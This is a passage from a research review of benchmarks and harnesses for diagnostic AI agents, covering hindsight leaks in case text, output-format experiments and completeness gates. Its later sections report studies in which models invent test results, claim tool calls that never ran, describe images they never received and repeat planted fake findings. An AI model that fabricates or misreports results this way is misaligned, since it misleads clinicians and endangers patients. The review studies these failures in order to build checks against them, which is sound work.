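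However, the study does not measure stopping directly, because the models received the next stage regardless of what they had suspected. Part of the gap may also come from the grading. If a grader expects a list of five diseases and a model has an independent 90% chance of naming each one, it will name all five only 59% of the time. MedAction's diagnosis block avoids this problem because it requires only one disease per turn.

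Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* that when an agent stops also depends on the model, the information the simulator returns and the rules of the protocol, and that overall benchmark results make these hard to separate. They reanalysed conversations from MedR-Bench, which is based on published case reports and allows at most five responses. An agent that gives its final answer in the fifth response may have judged its evidence sufficient or may have run out of turns.

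### Do simulated results give the answer away?

SDBench's Gatekeeper has the diagnosis in its input, so the results it invents for tests missing from the case could hint at that diagnosis. In the review of 508 replies described earlier, the physicians concluded after discussion that none gave it away. That is good evidence against obvious leaks, but someone reading the replies one at a time would not notice a slight bias across hundreds of blood values.

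In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) looked for such a tilt with a method they call HINDAUDIT. They used 27,489 emergency admissions from the Boston database, covering 50 common groups of diagnoses. They trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results. Then they had language models simulate results for some of the patients and ran the classifier on the simulated results. If these gave away the answer, the classifier should find the diagnosis more easily in them than in the real ones.

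Zhu and colleagues gave the simulator the patient's history with the diagnosis, the history without it, or only the patient's sex and main complaint. Adding the diagnosis improved the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and the simulated results were always less revealing than the real ones. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and decision rules before each run, and none of the five tests of the simulators met its rule for showing a leak. The classifiers were sensitive enough to detect other differences between simulated and real results, so the failure to find a leak is evidence against one.

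The simulated results had the opposite problem of containing too little information. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call signal retention:

retention = (simulated − chance) / (real − chance)

Here "simulated" and "real" are the average probabilities that the classifier assigns to the correct diagnosis from each kind of result. Chance is 1/50, or 0.02. In one group of 175 patients, the averages were 0.110 for simulated results and 0.264 for real ones. After subtracting chance from both, this means the simulated results retained about 37% of the information (0.090/0.244).

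Across all the patients tested, language models with instructions like the Gatekeeper's retained 16% to 32%, or 43% to 62% when measured with a more flexible classifier. DiagGym, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on real hospital records specifically to generate test results, did much better, with 72% and 76%. This suggests that training a simulator on patient data makes its results far more realistic than instructing a general model to be realistic.

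Poor simulation can lower an agent's score, because an agent that orders the right test may get an uninformative result. It can also raise the score by making patients too typical. Zhu and colleagues looked at real test results that were normal even though most patients with the same disease have abnormal ones. One simulator changed 61% of these results to abnormal when given the history and diagnosis, and 39% when given only the sex and main complaint.

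This is a serious problem for testing stopping rules. The man in the chest-pain example had a normal first troponin despite his heart attack, but a simulator of this kind might well have returned a raised one. An agent that always stops after one troponin would then have made the correct diagnosis, whereas with the normal result it would have sent him home.

Whether this changes agents' scores is less clear. In the main experiment, a small agent was right in 20.7% of cases with real laboratory results, 19.3% with simulated ones and 19.6% with none, so it hardly used the results. But a larger agent did use them in the 175 cases mentioned above, all with diseases that blood and urine tests usually identify. The correct disease was among its top five diagnoses 8 percentage points more often with simulated results than with real ones. Zhu and colleagues chose these cases after the main experiment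 and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the finding is only suggestive.

The experiment covers only laboratory results. A written scan report gives a simulator more freedom to hint at the diagnosis, for instance by describing a mass in words that suggest cancer. All the simulators were open models that the researchers could run themselves, so SDBench's Gatekeeper may do better or worse.

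If every properly specified order returns a simulated finding, the agent also never has to write a summary with an important result missing. SDBench therefore cannot show whether an agent would say the result is missing or invent one.

### Patients described in hindsight

Zhu and colleagues found a much larger problem in the text the agent reads at the start. Benchmarks built from hospital records often take this text from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is known. Some benchmarks use a language model to shorten the summary, then discard any version that names the disease.

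To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues prepared four descriptions of each of 1,053 patients. They asked four language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to use each description to choose the most likely of the 50 diagnosis groups.

| Text the models read | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary written by a language model, as in benchmarks | 39.7% |
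| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The triage record contains what staff noted on arrival, such as blood pressure and pain score. Compared with this record, the benchmark-style summary raised accuracy by about 14 points and the discharge history by about 20. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients from the same database, using a decision rule fixed in advance, and found gaps of 11 and 18 points.

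Deleting disease names did not close the gap. Revealing words remained, such as "melena" (black stool caused by bleeding in the gut). A patient may well have mentioned black stool on arrival, but a doctor writing afterwards knows to include it and to leave out symptoms that turned out not to matter. Style explains little of the difference, since rewriting the triage text in the summaries' narrative style added only 1.5 points.

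These gaps are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because the discharge history also includes the account of the current illness that any doctor would take. The triage version lacks this account because the database has no notes that emergency doctors wrote when they first saw the patient. The exact size of the gap for the discharge history is also uncertain, because it shrank from about 21 to 7 points for one model when Zhu and colleagues reworded the question.

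Six agents that could order tests also scored higher than they did with the triage version, by an average of 7.2 points with the benchmark-style summary and 12.5 points with the discharge history. Their ranking hardly changed, so a benchmark with this flaw can still show which of two agents is better if their scores are not too close. However, its accuracy figures are likely to be higher than the agents would achieve in a real emergency department.

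It can also make early stopping look safer than it is. In another of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, a simple text classifier that read only the discharge history predicted the diagnosis in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for one that read all the real examination results. When the opening text reveals this much, an agent can skip the tests and still do well, but at the bedside it would have to work from a much less helpful description.

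EDBench-CP probably has less of this problem than most, because its designers removed revealing statements from the histories. But they could not restore the symptoms that the original doctor had left out. AgentClinic's exam cases have a related weakness, because an exam question usually includes only details that help answer it or rule out another option.

Someone had to choose which details to include in SDBench's two- or three-sentence opening descriptions. The man in Argentina must have had dozens of blood values, but his description gives only the haematocrit. That choice is a hint that the haematocrit matters, but the physicians read the same description, so it does not by itself give the models an advantage over them.

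## Experiments that change the output format or add a checking step

When two agents get different scores in a simulated clinic, the difference may come from the model, the prompt, the harness or the cases. A controlled experiment changes one of these and keeps the others fixed. Researchers have run many such experiments on output formats, mostly with single questions rather than whole work-ups, but far fewer on checks enforced by code.

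### Accuracy with and without a required format

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models answer the same questions in plain language and in a required format such as JSON. The required format usually lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter formats tended to lower it more. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell by 38 percentage points on a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of several names, although fewer than 0.2% of its JSON replies had parsing errors. But on a medical diagnosis task, where models had to pick one of 49 diseases for a patient, JSON mode made Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably more accurate, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

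Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published by .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Kurt points out that the JSON prompt for the letter puzzle told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. With a prompt that showed the structure and a worked example, Llama 3 8B scored 77% when software enforced the format and 73% when it did not. Kurt has a commercial interest in this result, but the fault in the original prompt is clear from its text.

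Newer medical experiments give mixed results. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, had five models choose scans for 100 radiology requests. An answer counted as correct only if the type of scan, body region, contrast phase and urgency were all correct. With a JSON schema, GPT-5-Thinking's accuracy fell from 76% to 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 53% to 66%, and that of the three open models changed by three points or less.

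Besides changing the output format, the schema made the models choose from 31 body regions and a fixed list of contrast phases. Without it, they could describe both in their own words. GPT-5-Thinking lost 15 points on body region and 17 on contrast phase but gained 2 on urgency, so the fixed lists may explain much of its drop. Gemini's improvement could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals of its two scores overlap.

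Grading can also make a format look more harmful than it is. Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, asked models to find the lowest bone-density score in each of 300 reports. When the prompt demanded the number alone, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 37.3%. But in that condition a correct number with any extra words counted as wrong, so a more lenient parser might have accepted many of these answers. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5-mini stayed at about 99%.

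The largest effect in a medical test comes from a single case. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, described an asthma attack to each of five models 25 times per format. When the models had to answer with a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department), GPT-5.2 was right 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

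The effect reversed in a larger test with 60 cases and six models. For messages in a patient's own style, accuracy was 84.4% when models had to answer with a single letter and 78.7% when they answered in free text. On the four clearest emergencies, graders counted half of the free-text answers as not urgent enough, although all of those answers advised the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no letter for "today", so graders had to choose between the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Many free-text answers also made their advice depend on something the patient should check first. A diagnostic agent needs to be able to give such conditional advice, which a single letter does not allow.

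Outside medicine, the loss of accuracy from requiring an output format depends on the model and on how demanding the format is. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science and logic. All six open models lost accuracy on average, while three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the format was requested in the prompt. However, *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that a JSON format cut Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard maths problems from 88.7% to 52.5%.

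Differences between the schemas probably explain the contradiction. Lee and colleagues asked for little more than reasoning and an answer. Fan's schema also required a restatement of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and many of Haiku's replies hit the length limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing with this schema, but even Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5 points on competition maths, though that is only 7 answers out of 133. The longer MedAction prompt, with seven required sections per turn, resembles Fan's schema more than Lee's, so a small model might well do worse with it.

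### Reason first, then fill in the form

When the answer field comes before the reasoning, as in the sample turn from MedAction's shorter prompt, the reasoning cannot influence the answer. Tam and colleagues found this order in every JSON-mode reply that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to the letter puzzle.

A forced function call can remove a model's reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit maths answers this way, it wrote only the arguments of the call and scored 10%, compared with 60% in free text. Newer models can reason before they write a visible reply, but some interfaces don't allow this when a call is forced. *Hearsay* (2026) tested the diagnoses that models give when they have no medical image to look at. It ran Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking mode because Anthropic's interface disables thinking when the developer forces a tool call. A developer who forces a call at every turn to prevent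 format failures may also be disabling the reasoning that the diagnosis depends on.

Constrained decoding can also restrict a model's reasoning if it starts too early. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, had nine models pick out medical terms from Japanese case reports. Enforcing a schema barely changed the scores of seven models. The other two write out their reasoning before they answer, and the schema restricted that text as well, so Han and colleagues added a test in which the schema applied only to these models' final answers.

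Early commitment does not explain the asthma results, however. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models reasoned before choosing the wrong letter, while the Claude models chose correctly without extended thinking. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looked for another cause in three small open models, by training a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from a model's internal activity. The classifier worked almost perfectly in both formats while the model was reading the case (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00), but the signal was weaker when the model had to choose a letter. This suggests that the model detects the urgency but partly loses that information when converting its assessment into a permitted answer. The effect of requiring a letter varied between models. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 17 points lower with the requirement,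 while the 12-billion-parameter version scored 10 points higher.

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and fill in the structure afterwards. Lee and colleagues used one call to solve the problem and another to format the solution. This significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. In Fan's experiment, formatting after the reasoning brought Haiku 4.5 from 54% back up to 82%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one reply, because the software starts enforcing the structure when the model writes a trigger word.

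A simpler version puts a reasoning field before the answer field. In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, a "think" field of this kind significantly improved non-reasoning models at detecting complications around surgery. Reasoning models gained very little, presumably because they already reason before answering.

Using a second call to format the answer takes time and can introduce copying errors, which Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. Asking for reasoning and structure in one reply can also produce more format failures, and in *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, it lowered the share of valid replies for 62 of 95 models. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) argues that written-out reasoning does not reliably help with clinical text. For a diagnostic agent,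 a separate formatting step still seems the better default, because choosing the next test is closer to solving a problem than to extracting a term from a note.

### Obeying a format over many turns

Small models still often make format errors in clinical tasks when a prompt is the only control on their output. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), about 81% of replies from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters were parseable, compared with about 90% from models with 14 billion. The errors are often trivial, such as the formatting tags around the JSON, helpful remarks added to it and missing commas reported in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026).

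Retries do little to fix invalid output. In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three older models edit 70 hospital admission notes. The weakest, Mistral 7B, gave invalid output for 21% to 26% of the notes at the first attempt, and 19% to 21% of the notes still had invalid output after a second. If the second attempt had failed independently at the same rate, only 5% to 7% would have remained invalid, so the model mostly repeated its mistakes. When software enforced the schema, all three models produced valid output every time, but they still differed in how well they preserved the numbers in the notes.

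Stronger models do much better. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports that all 12,000 answers from GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were parseable, with up to four attempts for each. As in the tests by Sarvari and Al-fagih, this result includes retries, so it doesn't show how often the first attempt failed.

These figures all come from single replies, so they do not show whether compliance falls as a conversation grows. The best multi-turn figure from a clinical test is still from EDBench-CP, where 5.3% of cases contained a request that the harness could not carry out. If each case took six turns and errors were independent, the error rate would be slightly under 1% per turn. But the published results do not show whether the errors came early or late.

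Compliance could rise or fall as the turns accumulate. The format instructions end up further back in the text, which may weaken their effect. But each valid order stays in the text as an example for the next one, which may help, as examples improved compliance for 81 of the 95 models in *BRIDGE*. An early mistake would also remain as an example. A developer can find out how a particular agent behaves by counting its invalid replies at each turn. Schema enforcement largely removes the effect of turn number, because the software applies the same rules at every turn.

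### A gate that requires a complete history

A valid format is weak evidence that the content is right. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn requests into purchase orders. gpt-oss-120b got the content right in 83.0% of cases with a prompt alone and in 81.3% with an enforced schema. The paper recommends a separate verifier in code that blocks the order whenever a check fails.

Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination*, tested a gate of this kind on simulated patients. Their agent must ask about eight features of the main symptom: onset, location, duration, character, what makes it better or worse, whether it spreads, timing and severity. It attaches a tag such as "[FIELD:Onset]" to each question, and the code ticks off that item. If the agent says it is ready to diagnose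 while items are missing, the code blocks the diagnosis and lists them.

The full system adds a second step after the interview, in which the model produces five separate sets of possible diagnoses and the software measures how much they differ. The experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on 150 cases made from medical exam questions.

| Version | History items covered, of 8 | Sets of diagnoses per case | Correct |
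|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 2.4 | 1 | 38.0% |
| Gate only | 6.4 | 1 | 32.7% |
| Gate and five samples | 6.7 | 5 | 49.3% |

The gate raised the average number of history items the agent covered from fewer than three to more than six, out of eight. The average stayed below eight because the interview ended after 15 turns even if the history was incomplete. Eight questions should fit easily into 15 turns, so the agent must have spent many turns on repeated or untagged questions, or on announcing too early that it was ready. This suggests that it followed the tagging format imperfectly over a long exchange.

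The longer history did not by itself improve accuracy. With the gate alone, accuracy was 5.3 points lower than without it, a difference of eight cases that could be due to chance. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the model made poor use of the longer text when giving a single diagnosis.

The headline improvement, from 38.0% to 49.3%, comes from a comparison that favours the full system, because a case counted as correct if any diagnosis in the pooled sets matched the right one. Adding sets to the pool can only raise this score. If each set had an independent 32.7% chance of containing the right disease, at least one of five sets would contain it 86% of the time (1 − 0.673⁵). The real figure was much lower because sets for the same patient overlap heavily, but the increase from 32.7% to 49.3% does not require better reasoning.

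A fair test would also include five samples without the gate, which Srivastava and colleagues did not run. Alternatively, it could score one final diagnosis per case in every version, since clinicians have to choose a treatment without knowing which of a dozen diagnoses is right.

### Comparing five diagnoses by semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The software first groups answers that mean the same thing. In this system, a small language model puts two diagnoses in one group if it judges that each implies the other. If there are m groups and p is the share of answers in a group, then:

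H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all groups) / log₂ m

Suppose two of five samples give the diagnosis "heart attack", two give "myocardial infarction" and one gives "acid reflux". The first two terms mean the same thing, so there are two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and H is 0.72. If the two terms were counted separately, there would be three groups and H would be 0.96, even though four of the five answers agree. If all the answers fall into one group, H is set to 0.

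Srivastava and colleagues flag a case as uncertain when H is above 0.5. H averaged 0.93 in their experiment, so this rule would have flagged most patients and given doctors little useful information. One likely reason for the high average is that the formula works for single answers, but each sample here is a list of several diseases, and the software pools all the entries. If all five samples list the same three diseases, they agree completely, but the pool contains three groups of equal size and H reaches its maximum of 1.

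The entropy also had no effect on the accuracy figures, because the experiment left out the reviewing agent, which in the full design sees the flag and can send a diagnosis back for revision. Entropy was slightly lower for patients with more complete histories (a correlation of −0.18), but completeness accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Even an entropy measure that worked well would miss an error that all five samples share, such as one caused by a misleading statement in the history.

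### What a filled field leaves open

The gate marks an item complete as soon as the agent asks the tagged question, before the patient replies. The item therefore counts as complete even if the patient answers "I don't know" or the agent has tagged a question about location as one about severity. The developer could improve this by making the code wait for the reply and having a second model check that the reply answers the question. But that check would also depend on a language model, and a patient could still give a clear but wrong answer.

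Even a true and complete history may not be enough. The man with chest pain in the first example could have answered all eight questions before his first troponin came back normal, and this gate would have let the agent diagnose muscular pain. The patient who drank hand sanitiser could have answered them all without mentioning it. The two-troponin rule is stronger for chest pain because it checks the log for laboratory results rather than for questions the agent has asked, but the eight questions apply to almost any symptom.

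## Experiments on fabricated test results

### An order and its answer in the same reply

A rule that checks the log for two troponin results works only if the agent's orders run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a harness in which many orders never ran and the agents often reported results anyway.

Gurram gave 13 agents tasks with simulated tools for weather, calendars, shopping and medicine. The medical tools returned patient records, checked drugs for interactions and booked appointments. The model had to write a line beginning with "Action:" to use a tool, and it finished by writing one beginning with "Final Answer:".

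Suppose the task is to find out whether two drugs interact. The model writes an order for an interaction check, but no stop sequence halts it there, so it goes on to write "Final Answer:" and states that the interaction is moderate. Because the parser looks for a final answer before it looks for an order, the harness ends the run without carrying out the check, even though the answer reads like its result.

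The nine commercial models finished 469 runs without making any tool calls. In 462 of these, the model wrote an order and a final answer in the same reply. Some of the answers were harmless, such as refusals or placeholders. A language model that graded the answers classified 272 of the 469 (58%) as presenting an invented result or claiming an action that had not happened.

The rates varied greatly between models, as these examples show:

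| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |

The rates in the last column come from a simple rule that missed about a third of the cases the grading model flagged, so the true rates are probably higher. Models that called tools less often generally fabricated more. But GPT-4o-mini made no tool calls in 60% of its runs and still fabricated less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the harness is not the only cause.

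The harness is a large part of the cause of the fabrication, though. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% under native function calling. The grading model found fabrication in two thirds of the harness runs without a call, or 26% of all runs in the harness. If that two-thirds share stayed the same, native function calling would cut the model's fabrication rate to about 4%.

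The simulated tools do not seem to have caused the fabrication. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones such as web search. They fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The parser problem could still affect a new model. EDBench-CP, from 2026, also reads orders from plain text, and any harness that does so needs a rule for replies that contain both an order and a diagnosis.

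*MedBench v5* (2026) is a medical benchmark that omits, contradicts or delays information. When evidence arrived late, GPT-5.5 had a numerical fabrication ratio of 0.01 and a ratio of 0.10 for unsubstantiated facts of all kinds. This suggests that a recent model seldom invents numbers but makes other unsupported statements more often, though the result covers only one model in one condition.

### Comparing the answer with the log

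Gurram's validator uses ordinary code to check whether each value in the agent's answer appears in the logged tool results. It recognises values by type, such as a drug, a date or a temperature, and accepts averages and unit conversions of logged values. It also checks that the agent called the right tools with the right arguments. Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls to the simulated tools, and every one returned its logged result.

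Grading only the final answer can miss fabrication almost completely. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% with text matching and 5.6% with the validator. It called no tool in 94% of these runs. Text matching compares the answer with a short reference text, which in this benchmark only describes the task, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An answer with an invented temperature for Mumbai passes because it contains a word from the reference.

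Human annotators made the same mistake. Three of them labelled 100 runs and agreed closely with each other, but they saw only the answers and the same reference texts. The validator could check 85 of the runs and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. The replayed tool results supported the validator in 16 of these and were ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without calling any tool. A doctor who reads only an agent's summary is in a similar position to these annotators.

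The code that looks for a value in the log must also compare the patient number in the order with the one in the task, because the log may contain another patient's result. A potassium value copied from the wrong patient's record, for example, would match the log perfectly. Gurram tested this kind of error by changing one argument in the agent's first order to a wrong but valid one, such as a different patient number. In 277 tasks that the agents had solved without the change, every call still ran without an error after it, and the agents failed 186 of these tasks (67%). It was rare for an agent to notice the mistake and repeat the order correctly.

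Gurram also tested a monitor that withheld an answer if the agent had made two tool errors or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer, as measured by text matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

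The number check contributed nothing to this. Only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with more than half of all answers, partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported values. When Gurram rescored the runs with the validator, the monitor as a whole did worse than random. The number check also could not catch fabrication in runs without a tool call, because it had no results to compare the answer with. A simpler rule would catch those runs by rejecting any answer to a task that needs a tool when the log is empty.

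Checks on numbers should work better when the model has a narrower task. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system in which a language model writes a three-sentence summary of values supplied by the software. A filter rejects any summary containing a number it cannot trace to one of those values. According to the paper, this limits fabrication but not misinterpretation. For example, the filter would reject an invented troponin of 10 but pass a summary that called the real value of 86 normal.

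### Images that the model never received

An agent may also be asked to interpret a scan that never arrives, for example because an upload failed. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage* by asking models questions about images without attaching any, across 20 categories that included several medical ones. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added instructions common in evaluations of image models, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases.

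The invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. The model diagnosed diseases more often than it answered "normal", although "normal" was among the most common single answers. The diseases included melanoma and, for the ECG, a heart attack with ST elevation. If the ECG in the chest-pain example had failed to upload, a model like this might have sent the man for emergency treatment for the wrong type of heart attack.

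A model can answer questions about an image correctly without using the image. Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on six benchmarks, because the wording of the questions revealed many of the answers. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions that were not in its training data, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

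The models behaved differently when the prompt stated that the image was missing. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that it had no image and should guess than when they asked the question as though an image were attached. Asadi and colleagues think the model answers more cautiously when told to guess. *Mirage Probes* (2026) offers some evidence that the difference also exists inside the model. It reports that a simple classifier can detect from a model's internal activity that it is answering without an image.

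Training can remove the easiest version of the problem, in which a model describes a blank image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on the same question paired with the right image, a blank image, and a real image of the right kind that belongs to a different question. After training, the model no longer described blank images, but it still sometimes answered from the wrong scan and refused some questions about valid images.

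Training should not be necessary to handle a completely missing image, because the harness can check whether it attached a file and hold back the question if it didn't. A scan from the wrong patient is harder to catch, because the image may look plausible and the harness has to check the patient number stored with the file.

Models can also invent findings when they have the right image. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* reports a test in which GPT-5 described at least one nonexistent finding in 60% of examinations with the images attached, compared with 46.8% for the older GPT-4V. Log matching cannot catch these errors because the log correctly records that the model received the scan, so someone has to check the findings against the image.

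### False findings in the case description

A model may also accept a false finding that somebody else wrote. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, planted one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease in each of 300 short cases. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives as examples a "serum neurostatin" test and a "cardiac spiral sign".

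The researchers counted a response as a failure if the model repeated the fabricated detail or elaborated on it as if it were real. The six models failed in 50% to 82% of cases, averaging 66%. A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not help.

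Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later repeated the test with GPT-5, which failed in 65% of cases without the warning in its prompt and in about 8% with it. GPT-5 failed more often than GPT-4o without the warning, but the warning helped it far more. A developer who tested only one of the two prompts would badly misjudge the model.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classifies this design as unlike real clinical use because the false details are deliberate. The objection is reasonable, since doctors rarely write down the results of tests that don't exist. False statements about real tests and treatments are more likely to get into a record. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later experiment by the same group in which models repeated fabricated recommendations from discharge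 notes as if they were standard care.

The experiment is also relevant to agents because an agent can introduce a false finding itself, and everything it writes stays in the text it reads at the next turn. Qwen3.8-27B did this in EDBench-CP when it invented a CK-MB value. If models accept a nonexistent test in at least half of cases, they may well accept a made-up but plausible result for an ordinary test even more often, since nothing in their medical knowledge would contradict it.

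A check of the agent's log for fabricated test results has to search only the results that tools returned, not the agent's own earlier text. It also needs to treat the opening case description as a separate source, so that a doctor can tell which findings the agent obtained itself and which it was given.

### Orders that return nothing usable

Models seem to invent little when the prompt already contains every value they need. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports no confirmed invented clinical data in 135 letters that three models wrote to insurers from prompts containing all the relevant data. However, only five of the letters received a detailed manual review.

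An agent's test orders can fail to return a result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 tasks in which the model is forced to call a tool that never returns a usable value. The tasks cover 16 areas, including medical results, where a typical query asks for a patient's latest haemoglobin. The main model was Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 2025, and its prompt told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

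Sethi and colleagues call an answer dishonest if it states a value that the tool result does not support, or if it gives a false reason for withholding one. In the 688 tasks where the tool was supposed to supply the requested value, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, almost all of them because they stated a value. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported its own failure:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
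|---|---|
| Status "ok", value blacked out | 45.3% |
| Status "ok", corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", required field missing | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | 0% |
| Timeout | 0% |

These rates overstate how often the model invents a believable number, because they also count answers that repeat corrupted text, such as "#Zx!!" given as an account balance, which no reader would believe. An outdated value is more dangerous in medicine because yesterday's troponin result looks exactly like today's. An empty result is closest to a test that nobody ran, and even with empty results, about one answer in twelve was dishonest. The model gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable in only one of 5,111 responses.

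The medical tasks make up only a sixteenth of the benchmark, and Sethi and colleagues do not report a separate rate for them. Three other models, including the open model gpt-oss-120b, also fabricated more with this prompt than with a neutral one. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, is from the same family as the main model, and the researchers compared its labels with a human's on only 30 answers.

It is particularly easy to miss when an agent reads an empty result as a normal one. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a factory agent that looked up defects at a station it called "BOND-1". No station had that name, so the database returned zero rows, and the agent reported that the bonding station had no failures, when it actually had the highest defect rate on the line that week. A clinical agent could make the same mistake by searching for troponin under the wrong code and reporting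 that the patient has no raised values.

Log matching would not catch this, because the answer contains no invented number and the log contains a search that did return nothing. To prevent this, Chethan made the model choose from a list of existing identifiers. In an experiment with 72 tool calls, this reduced the share of invented identifiers from 43% to zero.

An empty reply can also lead an agent to search for alternatives. *AgentEHR* (2026) includes a run in which the agent found no records for a test code, then tried neighbouring codes one after another and found results for direct bilirubin and bicarbonate. This wastes turns, like the repeated orders in EDBench-CP, and creates a risk that the agent will report a related test in place of the one it first looked up.

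Some harnesses replace missing data without telling the agent. In the simulated clinic of *KlinikeBench* (2026), a missing laboratory result may come back as "not_available", but missing vital signs get fixed fallback values. An agent that reports one of these values as the patient's blood pressure has quoted its tool accurately, although nobody took the measurement. The fallback is just another simulated result in a benchmark, but in a hospital it would be a measurement fabricated by the harness, and no check on the model would find it.

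Benchmarks can also reward the wrong response to a failure. In Zhou, Yuan and colleagues' *AgentRobustBench* (2026), the first tool call returns a timeout, an error or a garbled reply. An agent earns full credit if it retries correctly and nothing if it gives up. Accuracy fell by about 30% across 21 mostly small models. Retrying once after a timeout is sensible, but this score doesn't distinguish an agent that says the laboratory system is down from one that makes up a value. An agent trained only on such a score would have no incentive to report a failure honestly.

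### Remedies

The parser problem is the easiest to fix. The developer can add a stop sequence after each order or switch to native function calling. The harness can reject any final answer that follows an order it has not carried out. Gurram recommends all three but did not measure how much each would reduce fabrication. These fixes should prevent most of the cases in that experiment, since 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs without a tool call had the same cause. They would not have prevented the invented CK-MB result, which appeared in a later turn, after real orders with real results.

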